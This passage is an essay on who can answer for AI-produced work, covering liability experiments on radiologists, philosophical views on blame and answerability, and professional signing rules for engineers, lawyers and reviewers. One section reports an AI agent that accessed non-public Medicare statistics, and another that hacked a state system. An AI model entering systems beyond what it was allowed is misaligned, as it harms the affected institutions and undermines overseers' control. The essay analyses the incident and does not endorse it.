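In the 2021 results, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. Agreeing with the AI raised the rating more than following standard practice did, even though the AI's advice was wrong for the patient whenever the doctor followed it. In the American repeat, agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points and the standard dose by 0.29.

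German doctors also rated a colleague as more reasonable for accepting a standard recommendation (6.03) than for rejecting one (5.31). Their opinions matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI recommended the high dose, none of the three groups in the repeat study rated accepting it meaningfully differently from rejecting it.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common, but the smaller effects in the repeat do not support this. Even the least popular decision in the 2021 study scored close to the middle of the scale, so participants were far from unanimous in condemning it. A written scenario also leaves out most of what happens in a trial, including the experts who would argue for each side.

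Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 participants in an experiment judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, warns that she could be worse off than if she had missed the abnormality without any AI. In the same line of research, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable when she had agreed with the AI than when she had disagreed, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Telling them how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient, a finding that AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports.

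The newest experiment in the series, published in March 2026 as the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects how people judge her. The 282 participants read about an invented malpractice case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. Her error and the patient's outcome were the same in both versions.

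The second reading evidently made her look more careful, but the experiment didn't test whether it made her more accurate. AJMC (2026) also points out that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. The clinic's doctor is in that position, because the software had marked the scan as clear.

### What a reviewer has to gain from agreeing

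These results give a reviewer a personal reason to agree with the machine. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology studies, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with AI, because if they turn out to be wrong, the disagreement will be used against them.

Let *p* be the chance a doctor thinks there is that the software has misread a scan. If the errors are equally serious, she will make the fewest by overruling the software whenever *p* is more than one half. But suppose she expects 2 units of blame for wrongly overruling it and 1 unit for wrongly accepting its reading. Her expected blame is then 2 × (1 − *p*) if she overrules it and *p* if she accepts. To protect herself, she should overrule it only when *p* is more than two thirds, so she will accept a reading even if she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is wrong.

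The experiments don't measure how much more blame she should expect, so the 2 is an illustration. Some pressure to agree may help, since a doctor who often overrules software that is right 97% of the time will usually make the results worse. But the same pressure discourages her from overruling the software when she has noticed something it missed, and catching what it missed is the main reason to have her review the scan.

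The pressure also depends on what the software has found. If the doctor clears a scan that the software flagged and a tumour turns up later, she has missed something the software found, which mock jurors judged harshly. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary test and probably less reason to sue. She therefore has a strong reason not to clear a flagged scan, even when she is nearly certain that the flag is wrong. She has less to fear from disagreeing when the software has cleared a scan and she suspects a tumour, because the likely result of a mistake is another unnecessary test.

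A doctor who wants to avoid blame may also review scans when her review would add errors that could harm patients. The no-fault argument implies that she does nothing wrong by skipping such a review, but a jury might still blame her for not looking.

The clinic can reduce this conflict by recording how often the software is wrong and how often its doctors are right to overrule it. If nine out of ten flags are false alarms, a doctor who cleared a flagged scan after studying it will look less reckless. If the records show that doctors' checks add errors, a doctor who relied on the software can better explain to a family why nobody checked.

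## Can a person take responsibility for work they did not review?

Suppose the clinic stops asking its doctors to sign reports and instead asks one manager to sign a document each January. The document makes her responsible for every scan the software will read that year, although she won't look at any of them. If she accepts only a duty to pay, her signature works like a guarantee for a friend's loan, which binds her even though she borrowed nothing. It is harder to see how a signature could make her to blame for a tumour the software misses in June.

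The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that liability can pass from one person to another but fault can't. Hannah Arendt agrees in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), quoting his claim that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the example of societies that punished a whole family, clan or tribe for what one member did. Being punished didn't make the relatives wrongdoers. Criminal law likewise normally allows courts to punish only people who were at fault. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) calls this rule canonical, though it looks for an alternative.

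In Feinberg's examples, somebody did wrong and other people bore the consequences. When good software misses a tumour, there may be no wrongdoer. In that case, a manager who takes the blame isn't taking it over from anyone, so her acceptance would have to create the blame.

### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, think a person can become responsible for work they did not review by accepting responsibility for it. Robert Sparrow had argued that armies should not use weapons that set their own goals, because nobody, not even the commander, could fairly take the blame for a war crime such a weapon committed. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the commander can fairly accept the blame herself, even though it would be unfair for others to assign it to her.

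Under Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" proposal, someone of high rank, such as a general or a president, agrees beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, in exchange for the office and its prestige. She must know that the weapons make their own decisions, and she must agree freely. If someone forces her to sign, the responsibility arguably falls on whoever forced her. She needs no other connection to the crime. Champagne and Tonkens compare this connection to the one between a word and the thing it names, which exists only because people agree on it. They admit that the mechanism resembles scapegoating, but they think consent removes the arbitrariness that makes scapegoating unfair. They would also give her the credit when the weapons behave well.

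Their precedent is the ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' conduct even when nobody can trace it to anything she did. They also expect a practical benefit, because an officer who faces punishment has a reason to make sure the weapons are safe. They conclude that the army shouldn't deploy the weapons if no officer will sign, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept such terms. A clinic could likewise ask managers who have seen the software's record whether they would answer for it. If none would, something is wrong with either the software or the job on offer.

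### Can consent create blame?

In 2022, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener objected that the commander's signature makes no difference to whether she deserves blame. If she wasn't at fault, she doesn't deserve it, and signing can't change that, just as people can't make themselves deserve hatred by announcing that they do. If she was at fault, perhaps because she sent out a weapon that she knew was defective, she deserves blame whether or not she signed. Kiener argues that this holds on all the main theories, which treat blame as a negative moral judgment, a feeling of resentment or a change in a relationship. On each of them, blame must respond to a fault, or it is only sadness or disappointment. He thinks the same is true of punishment, because a criminal conviction condemns the person convicted.

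Kiener's objection succeeds against a pure blank check, but it slightly understates the effect of signing, because accepting a job gives people new duties. If the manager has agreed to check the software's error rate every month and doesn't, she is at fault, while a colleague who never took the job isn't. Signing can therefore affect whether she deserves blame later, but it can't make her blameworthy for an error that happens when she has done everything she agreed to do.

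Champagne and Tonkens could point out that the law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. Kiener replies that these strict liability offences are mostly minor, carry little stigma and usually place the burden on whoever profits from the risky activity. A commander would face conviction for killing civilians, and she uses the weapons for her country, not for her own gain. Her consent makes this less unfair, but she gives it once, when she takes the post, without knowing what the weapons will do. Letting her accept or refuse responsibility for each operation would give her more control, but the more freely she could refuse, the more often nobody would be liable.

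This second objection is less damaging than the first. On Champagne and Tonkens's view, the army should not deploy the weapons if nobody accepts responsibility for the operation, and if it doesn't, there is no responsibility gap. The objection applies mainly when a commander inherits weapons already in use, or when the army deploys them without her agreement.

The clinic's manager knows roughly how many errors to expect, so her consent is better informed than the commander's. Blaming her would be no fairer, though, because she would be agreeing to take the blame about 300 times a year for running the most accurate service available.

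### Taking on the duty to answer

Kiener keeps the idea that people can take responsibility by declaring it, but he replaces blame with answerability. For him, answerability can include explaining, apologising, following up on the people harmed and preventing a repeat. Someone can take it on before any harm occurs, as the manager does in January, or afterwards, by telling a family that she will answer for what happened to them.

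Kiener supports this with a comparison to promises. The philosopher David Owens thinks promises bind people partly because it is good to have some authority over what others must do. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport, you can hold her to it or let her off. Kiener argues that people who have been harmed have a similar interest in being owed an explanation and in deciding whether to insist on it. If the manager explains the missed tumour only as a favour, the family cannot insist on an explanation. People involved in the harm also benefit from being able to take on this duty, because it lets them help the family and mend the relationship.

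Kiener adds a second argument, based on Thomas Scanlon's theory that moral principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. A principle that lets people make themselves answerable seems to meet this standard, because it helps those who were harmed and the burden falls on someone who chose to bear it.

Kiener argues that a person can take responsibility only if she took part in developing or using the system, because an offer from a stranger could insult the victim's family or distract attention from the people who should answer for the harm. He thinks the offer is worth more if the person was close to the harm in time or place, and if she contributed significantly to it. These two measures can favour different people. The doctor who passed on the result was close to the harm but contributed little, while the engineer who trained the software contributed a lot from far away.

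One objection is that the declaration is unnecessary, because if the family badly needs an explanation and the manager can easily give one, surely she ought to give it anyway. Kiener answers that people can't create an obligation by wanting it to exist, just as a neighbour can't oblige you to paint his house by wishing you had to. A general duty to help people in need may not give this particular family a claim on this particular manager. A sincere apology also presupposes that the speaker was responsible. Finally, where many people could answer, a declaration lets the family know whom to ask. This last point is probably the most important in practice, because a family faced with a developer, a clinic and a health authority gains a lot from having one person to contact.

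Kiener accepts that his proposal does nothing about blame and may only narrow the gap in answerability, because perhaps nobody will volunteer. He thinks people sometimes have a duty to come forward, when the harm is severe and nobody else could answer in a meaningful way. Employers can also make answerability a condition of a job. This is fairer than making blame a condition, because the person has to take part in a conversation rather than accept punishment for something she couldn't help.

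It may still seem odd that anyone could become responsible for a past event by saying so. A promise is about what the speaker will do, but the tumour had already grown when the manager spoke. In later work, Kiener responds that the manager was answerable all along.

### The lorry driver

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this *strict moral answerability* because it doesn't depend on fault. It is much less severe than strict liability. The driver can show that he took care, and if he did, nobody should blame him. His answer may be short, perhaps only that he did his best and what went wrong was beyond his control. Kiener thinks he owes the parents this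 answer even if they already know it.

The argument builds on John Gardner's claim that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach and can't, he has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow, making it up to them in another way or at least apologising. The driver had a reason not to hit anyone. He can no longer act on it, but he can face the parents, explain what happened and make clear that their child's life mattered. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would insult them. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains why the driver mustn't walk away, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

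The comparison with the beach isn't exact, because the father left something undone, whereas the driver drove as carefully as he should have. If the driver's only duty was to take care, he met it, and there is no unmet reason for Gardner's principle to apply to. Kiener replies that there is still a mismatch between what the precautions were for and what happened. That is enough for the principle to apply if the driver had a reason not to hit the child, in addition to his duty to drive carefully. He probably did, since the point of driving carefully is to avoid such deaths.

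Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so he reaches the opposite conclusion, that the driver isn't answerable for the death. After causing harm, a person might stand by the reason she acted on, or she might see something to change in how she decided. The driver can do neither, because he never thought he had a reason to hit a pedestrian and nothing about his driving needs to change.

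The disagreement matters less for the clinic. Shoemaker can hold the manager answerable for choosing the software, because that choice was a judgment she can defend or revise. Kiener would also hold her answerable for the missed tumour. If the choice was right, Shoemaker's view seems to let her sincerely express only regret to the family, while Kiener's lets her apologise for the missed tumour.

### Too many people to answer

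Kiener then replaces the driver with AI. Many people now have a part in an accident, including the engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and users, and each had a duty to guard against crashes. In one example, Carol has written software that speeds up a self-driving vehicle when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. The software and the tyres caused the crash only in combination, and neither Carol nor Dan was at fault.

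Kiener holds both of them answerable for the whole crash. He borrows from Michael Zimmerman the idea that someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, so one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. A small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, or make it sensible to approach someone else first, but it doesn't remove the duty. Kiener exempts people whose work played no part in the accident. If Carol had built a backup system that would have failed in the same way but was never used, only Dan would have to answer.

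On this view, AI leaves many people responsible, which is a problem because nobody can hold them all to account and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. In the clinic example, a hundred clinics with the same software would together misread about 30,000 scans a year. An engineer at the developer who spent an hour with each family would need about 17 years of full-time work to cover one year's errors.

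According to Kiener's earlier idea, a manager who takes responsibility permits others to hold her answerable, so she can't complain that they singled her out. This also answers the doubt about creating responsibility from nothing, because on the new account she was already answerable and has only agreed to answer first. But her offer shouldn't excuse the others. She will often need Carol to explain the software to her, so the engineers may have to meet much of their own duty by giving her honest information.

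*Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) develops these ideas into a longer theory around the Lorry Driver Paradox, a set of three claims that each look plausible but can't all be true. The driver did nothing wrong, yet he owes the parents something that a bystander doesn't. Kiener proposes strict answerability as the best solution and draws on two legal practices. The first is that in some criminal cases the defendant has to prove a defence, instead of the prosecution having to disprove it. Something similar would help the patient's family, who can't easily find out how the clinic tested its software. The second is a state's waiver of its immunity from foreign courts. A person who takes responsibility seems to do much the same, by giving up an objection she could have raised to answering.

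### Duty or generosity?

Susan Wolf and David Enoch also think that a blameless person shouldn't walk away from harm she caused, but they explain it differently. Wolf points out that people affect one another by accident as well as on purpose, and she thinks it is good to acknowledge this. She compares someone who accepts responsibility for accidental harm to a generous person, who gives up something of her own to help others. Enoch holds that the lorry driver isn't responsible just after the accident but can take responsibility, and ought to. He limits this to the "penumbra" of a person's agency, meaning events at its edge that she didn't fully control, which excludes events far outside anyone's agency, such as the movements of the planets.

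Suppose the clinic's manager refuses to speak to the family. Wolf's account suggests she lacks a virtue. On Enoch's, she is failing to take a responsibility she ought to take. On Kiener's 2024 account, she is refusing something she already owes, so the family can demand it. His view gives the family the strongest claim, but it also gives them the same kind of claim against a software tester they have never heard of. Enoch's penumbra could leave the tester out, but it is too vague to settle many cases. Kiener's test, which is whether someone was involved in developing or using the system, is clearer but covers a great many people.

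### Does responsibility require the ability to check?

Writing mainly for pathologists in *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue that researchers must vouch for their results to protect society from false medical findings, and that "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility". This seems to rule out taking responsibility for most work that a person did not review.

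A person who has not reviewed a piece of work, and has no other evidence about it, cannot vouch for it, in the sense of telling other people from their own knowledge that it is correct. A manager who has never seen a scan, for example, can't tell a patient that it is clear. Nobody should blame her for overlooking an error she had no way to find, either. But liability does not depend on review, because an insurer can pay for a misread scan that it could never have checked. The manager can also be answerable for using the software, because she can explain why the clinic relied on it whether or not she can read a scan.

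The principle also requires only that a person be able to check the work, not that they do so. Taken literally, it allows a doctor to take responsibility for a scan she could have opened but didn't. Lotz and Wenzel go further and allow people to check the tool instead of each result. A laboratory, for example, validates an analyser against reference standards and then doesn't re-check it at every use. This works if the task is fixed and the test cases represent it, which is roughly true of reading scans.

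When an AI agent gets a different research question every time, its average performance is a poor guide to whether its next result is right, and the record of its steps is usually too long for anyone to read. Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating the agent's parts, such as an image-analysis model or a database search, while people review how the agent combined them. So they accept the separability claim for repeated tasks that people can test and resist it for open-ended ones. Since they also insist that researchers stay responsible for what they delegate, they should probably conclude that nobody should publish a result if people can check neither the result nor the tool that made it.

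### An editor who serves the sentence

According to German History in Documents and Images, Imperial Germany's press law of 1874 banned censorship but kept editors criminally responsible for what their papers printed. Editors often went to prison for insulting the monarch, but an ordinary editor could at least read an article and refuse to print it.

Suppose a newspaper got round this law by paying a man well to hold the title of editor, take no part in producing the paper and serve any prison sentences. He knows the terms and accepts them freely. If consent were all that mattered, the arrangement would be fair. Champagne and Tonkens could object that he has no rank and never decided to publish anything, but then their theory depends on authority over the decision as well as on consent.

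Feinberg's distinction explains what is wrong with the punishment. The man can serve the sentence, but he can't take over the fault of whoever wrote or approved the article. Nor could he answer for it. If the paper had defamed someone, he couldn't tell her why it printed the story or make sure that it stopped. The publisher could print what it liked as long as it paid his wage. The clinic's manager would be in much the same position if she signed the January document for a bonus and had no power over the software.

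### An executive before a parliamentary committee

On 6 October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, about a breach by one of the company's AI agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that in June the agent accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent reached no personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

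This incident shows how someone can answer for a machine's act that nobody had reviewed. It isn't an example of a machine doing a job better than people, though, because the agent shouldn't have been in the system at all.

Kwon apologised for the intrusion and for OpenAI's handling of it. He told the committee that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*) and that the company had wanted more facts before telling anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The delay is easier to judge than the intrusion, because people at OpenAI chose to wait. They are answerable for that choice even on Shoemaker's view, and they may well have been at fault. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that gaps in accountability come from deliberate or negligent choices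 by institutions, not from the technology itself. The delay fits that description, because nothing about the agent forced the company to wait.

The intrusion fits strict answerability well. OpenAI ran the agent and had a duty to keep it out of other people's systems, so the company owed Australia an answer before anyone had worked out whether its precautions were reasonable.

Kwon's own responsibility is less clear. His job is strategy, so he may have had little to do with the agent. He could answer on OpenAI's behalf, as Bovens's definition of accountability allows, without being answerable for the intrusion himself. Sam Altman, who runs the company, declined to appear. Besides apologizing, Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify anyone affected immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and was monitoring models in real time during tests. KBC reports that he credited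 the monitoring with letting the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Kiener includes this kind of follow-up and precaution in answering for harm, although the alert also shows that an agent had broken in somewhere else.

Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, Information Age reports. People can't ask anyone to answer for a harm they don't know about, so Australia depended on the company's willingness to report itself. In November, the prime minister said that Australia would make such reports compulsory and consider changing its criminal law to deal with serious misconduct, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government's review had recommended an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable measures to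 prevent their models from causing harm, Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports. That offence would punish a company for its own failure to take care, rather than make it liable for any harm its models cause.

### What makes an assignment fair?

The clinic can fairly ask its manager to answer for 10,000 scans that she won't read, but only on certain conditions.

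The person who takes responsibility for the software's work has to accept the role knowing what it involves. Before she signs, the clinic should show her how often the software errs, which patients it does worst on and what nobody has tested. She should be able to refuse without losing her current job. Her acceptance should cover only a particular version of the software, used on particular kinds of patients for a set period. If the developer changes the software, or the clinic wants to use it on children, she should get to decide again. This answers part of Kiener's complaint about the commander, who makes one choice and can't foresee its consequences.

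She also needs the authority to stop the software. Without it, she can do little to fulfil her duty to guard against harm and is only there to absorb blame, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. She must also be able to use that authority in practice. At 10,000 scans a year, stopping the software for one working day leaves about 40 patients waiting. If she has no doctors ready to read those scans, or needs approval from a director who is worried about the queue, she will probably leave the software running.

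To give a family a useful answer, she needs the test results, the error records, the developer's warnings and a way to question the engineers. She also needs to hear about errors that no patient has noticed. Otherwise she answers only to families who discover an error themselves, and the clinic can keep its record looking good by not investigating.

Finally, she needs the means to put things right. She should be able to reopen the family's case, get compensation paid quickly, and recall other patients when one error suggests a pattern. This takes time as well as money. If all 300 errors were discovered and each family needed five hours, she would spend 1,500 hours a year on them, which is most of a full-time job. A developer with a hundred such clinics would need a department to do this work.

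If the manager meets these conditions, it is fair to demand answers from her, but not to blame her for every error that remains. If the clinic's director keeps the power to stop the software and the money to compensate patients, the manager does not become responsible by signing, and the family should seek answers from the director.

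## What do professions require of the person who signs?

The clinic and its manager can choose the terms of the January document, but for many professionals a licensing board, a court or a journal has already decided what their signature means. It may certify that the signer examined that piece of work, as the clinic's doctor implies when she signs a report, or that she supervised the process that produced it, which is all the manager could truthfully claim.

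If a rule gives the signature the first meaning and the signer never opened the file, her certificate is false even when the work contains no mistakes. A better machine doesn't change that, though it makes the false certificate less likely to harm anyone.

### The engineer's seal

In the United States, state boards license engineers, who sign and seal the plans they are responsible for. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code of ethics forbids them to sign plans on subjects they lack competence in, or any plan "not prepared under their direction and control".

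State rules call much the same idea *responsible charge*. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* explains that a model law for the states defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. NSPE itself interprets the term to mean that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and that she or people under her authority must make the engineering decisions. An engineer who only reviews the drawings after somebody else has finished them is not in responsible charge, however careful her review.

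Engineers call sealing work without that involvement *plan-stamping*. When a public agency makes most of the design decisions itself and hires outside engineers to prepare the drawings, NSPE considers it unethical for the outside engineers to seal them if they never had full responsibility for the design. It says the agency's own engineers should sign instead.

Other rules put more weight on review. In one case, an engineer checked all the calculations in a set of plans, found them accurate and sealed them. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee decided that he had not broken the society's code, which at the time let engineers seal plans they had either reviewed or supervised (ASCE, 2005). A Utah statute, as published by Counsel Stack, also lets an engineer seal plans by another licensed engineer or architect after reviewing them thoroughly and making any necessary corrections.

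Engineers can even seal work they have not examined in detail. Under the code in NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, one engineer may coordinate a whole project and seal all its documents, provided that the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed that segment. She is signing for the process, and can do so because other engineers have taken responsibility for the parts. Utah's rule similarly assumes that the person who drew the plans holds a licence. If software prepares a segment, no licensed preparer has taken responsibility for it.

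### An ethics opinion on AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied its code to AI in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An experienced environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, then checked the key facts against journal articles. She also used an AI drafting tool she didn't know well to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, and gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

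The board decided the report had stayed under her direction and control because she had reviewed it thoroughly, but faulted her for uploading the client's information without permission and leaving out citations. It called her handling of the plans unethical because she had not maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output.

The decision on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, which treats reviewing work after it is done as insufficient. The engineer had chosen the source material and refined the prompts, so perhaps the board counted this as taking part in the preparation. If so, an engineer can direct and control software by giving it instructions and checking its output.

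The board also compared AI to an engineering intern, whose recommendations the engineer should challenge and understand before accepting. The comparison works as long as the engineer knows more than the intern. In this case the tool had left out safety features, so the board did not have to consider software that designs better than the engineer who seals its plans.

State boards have mostly asked for review as well. In 2025 NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, adopted a position statement requiring licensed professionals to independently check AI output before using it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, passes the statement on to engineers in the state but notes that the statement is not part of Idaho law. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and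 Land Surveyors tells engineers to review AI output and holds them responsible for whatever they seal.

North Carolina's licensing board has the strictest wording. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Read literally, this prevents engineers from sealing any work better than they could have produced themselves.

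Suppose software designs a bridge truss that is 15% lighter than any an engineer's firm has produced. The engineer could not have found the design herself, but she can calculate whether each part will carry its load, using the same methods she would use on her own truss. The board may have meant to require only this kind of check, in which case its wording is stricter than it intended.

Someone can therefore be good at checking a machine that outperforms her, if the work is easier to check than to do. Reading a scan is no easier to check than to do, because to check whether the software has missed a tumour, the clinic's doctor has to look for one herself, which the software does better.

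### Lawyers, authors and accountants

Much of a lawyer's work is easy to check. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that how much checking AI output needs depends on the tool and the task.

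State courts impose similar duties. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were made up. He had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and had not read the result before filing it. The court said that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it, wherever the citation came from.

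This duty still makes sense when the AI is a better legal researcher than the lawyer, because anyone can look up a case and see whether it contains the quoted sentence. A lawyer who does this will catch nearly every invented quotation and remove hardly any real ones, so checking improves the brief even if the AI rarely makes one up. It is harder to judge whether a real case supports the argument, and a lawyer who disagrees with the AI about that may well be wrong.

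Scientific journals require authors to accept responsibility for more than they could personally check. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors must approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all aspects of it, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. A statistician can promise this without being able to read the biopsies her co-author analysed. If a reader later doubts the analysis, she has to help find out whether it is right. She would have the same duty if a machine had read the biopsies better than her co-author could.

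Peer reviewers, who advise journals and conferences on what to publish, have less room to rely on others, because the editor asked for their own judgment. In 2026 ICML, a large machine-learning conference, gave its reviewers two sets of rules. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish the text but limited how much of the criticism they could delegate. The organisers reported hiding instructions in papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations.

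Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, objects that such tests show whether someone used AI but not whether she can defend what she submitted. Ye would accept a criticism that a model wrote if the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. This standard is stricter than it seems for a reviewer who is less capable than the model. If the model finds a flaw in a proof she can't follow, she can't claim the criticism as her own, even though the editor would want to know about it. She could still pass it on if she said that it came from a model and that she couldn't confirm it.

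Accountants, like many other professionals, divide work between a preparer and a reviewer. Ng and Ng, in a newspaper column on human review, point out that a reviewer who doubted a figure could once ask the preparer how he reached it, and the preparer had something to lose if his answer was wrong. When AI prepares the work, it can also give an explanation, but that explanation is further generated text and may not describe what the AI actually did. Ng and Ng conclude that the reviewer has become the only accountable person in the process and must examine the evidence and assumptions closely enough to make the judgment her own.

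A reviewer who can't question the preparer loses one reason to rely on the work and needs another. She can get one by going through the evidence herself, but she doesn't always have to. A long record of the software's results might give her a better reason, particularly if she would reach the wrong figure more often than the software does.

### Contracts for coding software

Most programmers are not licensed, so contracts set some of the duties that codes of ethics set in other professions. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the terms and documentation for software agents that write code. GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, makes individual users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating AI output before they use it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents for enterprise customers that they searched.

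A search for 21 expressions connected with checking output found nine of them in the individual terms and none in the enterprise terms written specifically for generative AI. The other two enterprise documents each contain one, in a passage that imposes no duty to check.

Other providers' terms give little support to the idea that companies need fewer reminders than individuals do. Anthropic uses six of the expressions in its consumer terms and six in its commercial ones, and Sourcegraph tells business customers that they must review and validate output before use. The GitHub result shows that the wording differs, but not that companies may skip review, because Farrag and Saber did not retrieve some further documents that GitHub's agreement refers to, and the general law may impose a duty that a contract doesn't mention. The study is also a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

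Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, makes users responsible in its terms for evaluating any suggestion the software makes. It also offers a product that can approve proposed code changes by itself if their risk falls below a level the user has set. Farrag and Saber note that on the ordinary reading of such a contract, the user stays responsible after handing over the evaluation. She sets the criteria once and then answers for approvals she never sees, so the contract already separates responsibility from review.

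### Do the reasons for signing survive?

Professions have at least four reasons for requiring a signature, and they don't all depend on the signer's skill.

The rule against signing outside one's competence exists because an incompetent signer can't recognise mistakes. But the codes require only a minimum standard of competence, not that the signer be better than whoever, or whatever, did the work. An engineer doesn't become incompetent when somebody releases better software, so she can satisfy the rule while her corrections make the plans worse. The reason for the rule still holds for work that is easier to check than to do, like the truss, but mostly not for a scan.

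A signature also gives a licensing board someone to discipline. This reason for requiring one doesn't weaken as software improves, because a board can take away an engineer's licence but has no power over a program. But it doesn't justify requiring the engineer to inspect each output, because the board could instead discipline her for using software she hadn't tested on the kind of soil at the site.

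The seal also gives notice to people who rely on the plans, such as the official who grants a building permit. It saves him from investigating the engineer's work himself, but only if he knows what she did. If he thinks the seal means she examined the plans when she only supervised the software, he may skip a check he would otherwise have made.

Professional bodies disagree about how much to tell clients. NSPE's ethics board found no general duty to disclose the use of AI unless a contract requires it, but recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a large part. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value and inspect property, requires them to tell clients in writing beforehand when and why they will use AI in a way that affects the service. The RICS rule is better suited to machines that outperform people, because a client who knows that nobody will examine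 the output can object before anyone relies on it.

Finally, clients want a lawyer who is on their side. A lawyer has to keep her client's secrets and put the client's interests before those of a software company, even if the software is better at research than she is. But if checking the software's work would cost the client $5,000 and leave the contract no better, loyalty requires her to recommend against it.

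### Is review by a weaker performer a ritual?

Critics can say that a signature from someone who can't improve the work is a ceremony. Farrag and Saber report that Romanchuk and Bondar use the term *ritual review* for cases where a reviewer's decision to approve or reject no longer depends on what she understands. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, but GitHub's controls show how it could happen. By default, a person with the right permissions has to click a button to approve automated jobs before they run on a change that GitHub's agent has proposed, and the button works whether or not that person has read the change.

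That reviewer could fix the problem by trying harder, but more effort may not help a reviewer who is worse at the task than the machine. The experiments on human review found that such a person can make the work worse even when she reviews it carefully. Her review and signature would then take time and reassure people without good reason.

Opinion within a profession doesn't refute this. Dorner, Thode and colleagues surveyed 100 software developers at five companies for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2026), and 47% expected to spend more time reviewing code in five years, while 23% expected less. Some thought people would have to keep reviewing AI's code for legal reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, but a review done mainly for legal reasons is what the critics mean by a ritual.

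Review may have benefits other than catching errors. Farrag and Saber cite a study of code review at Microsoft in which only 14% of comments concerned defects, while 29% suggested other improvements to the code. They also cite research on three software projects where components that received little discussion in review had more defects after release. This is some evidence that a real review does more than a nominal one. But people, not machines, wrote the code in those projects, and hurried teams may both write worse code and discuss it less.

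A better reply is that the signer may have information the machine lacks. Suppose software designs a retaining wall that is safe for the soil and loads it was given, but the client has told the engineer by telephone that delivery lorries will park above the wall. The engineer can see that the wall is wrong for its purpose, even though she is worse than the software at designing walls. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement* makes a similar claim about surveyors, whose judgment has to frame the work at the input stage before they take responsibility for the result.

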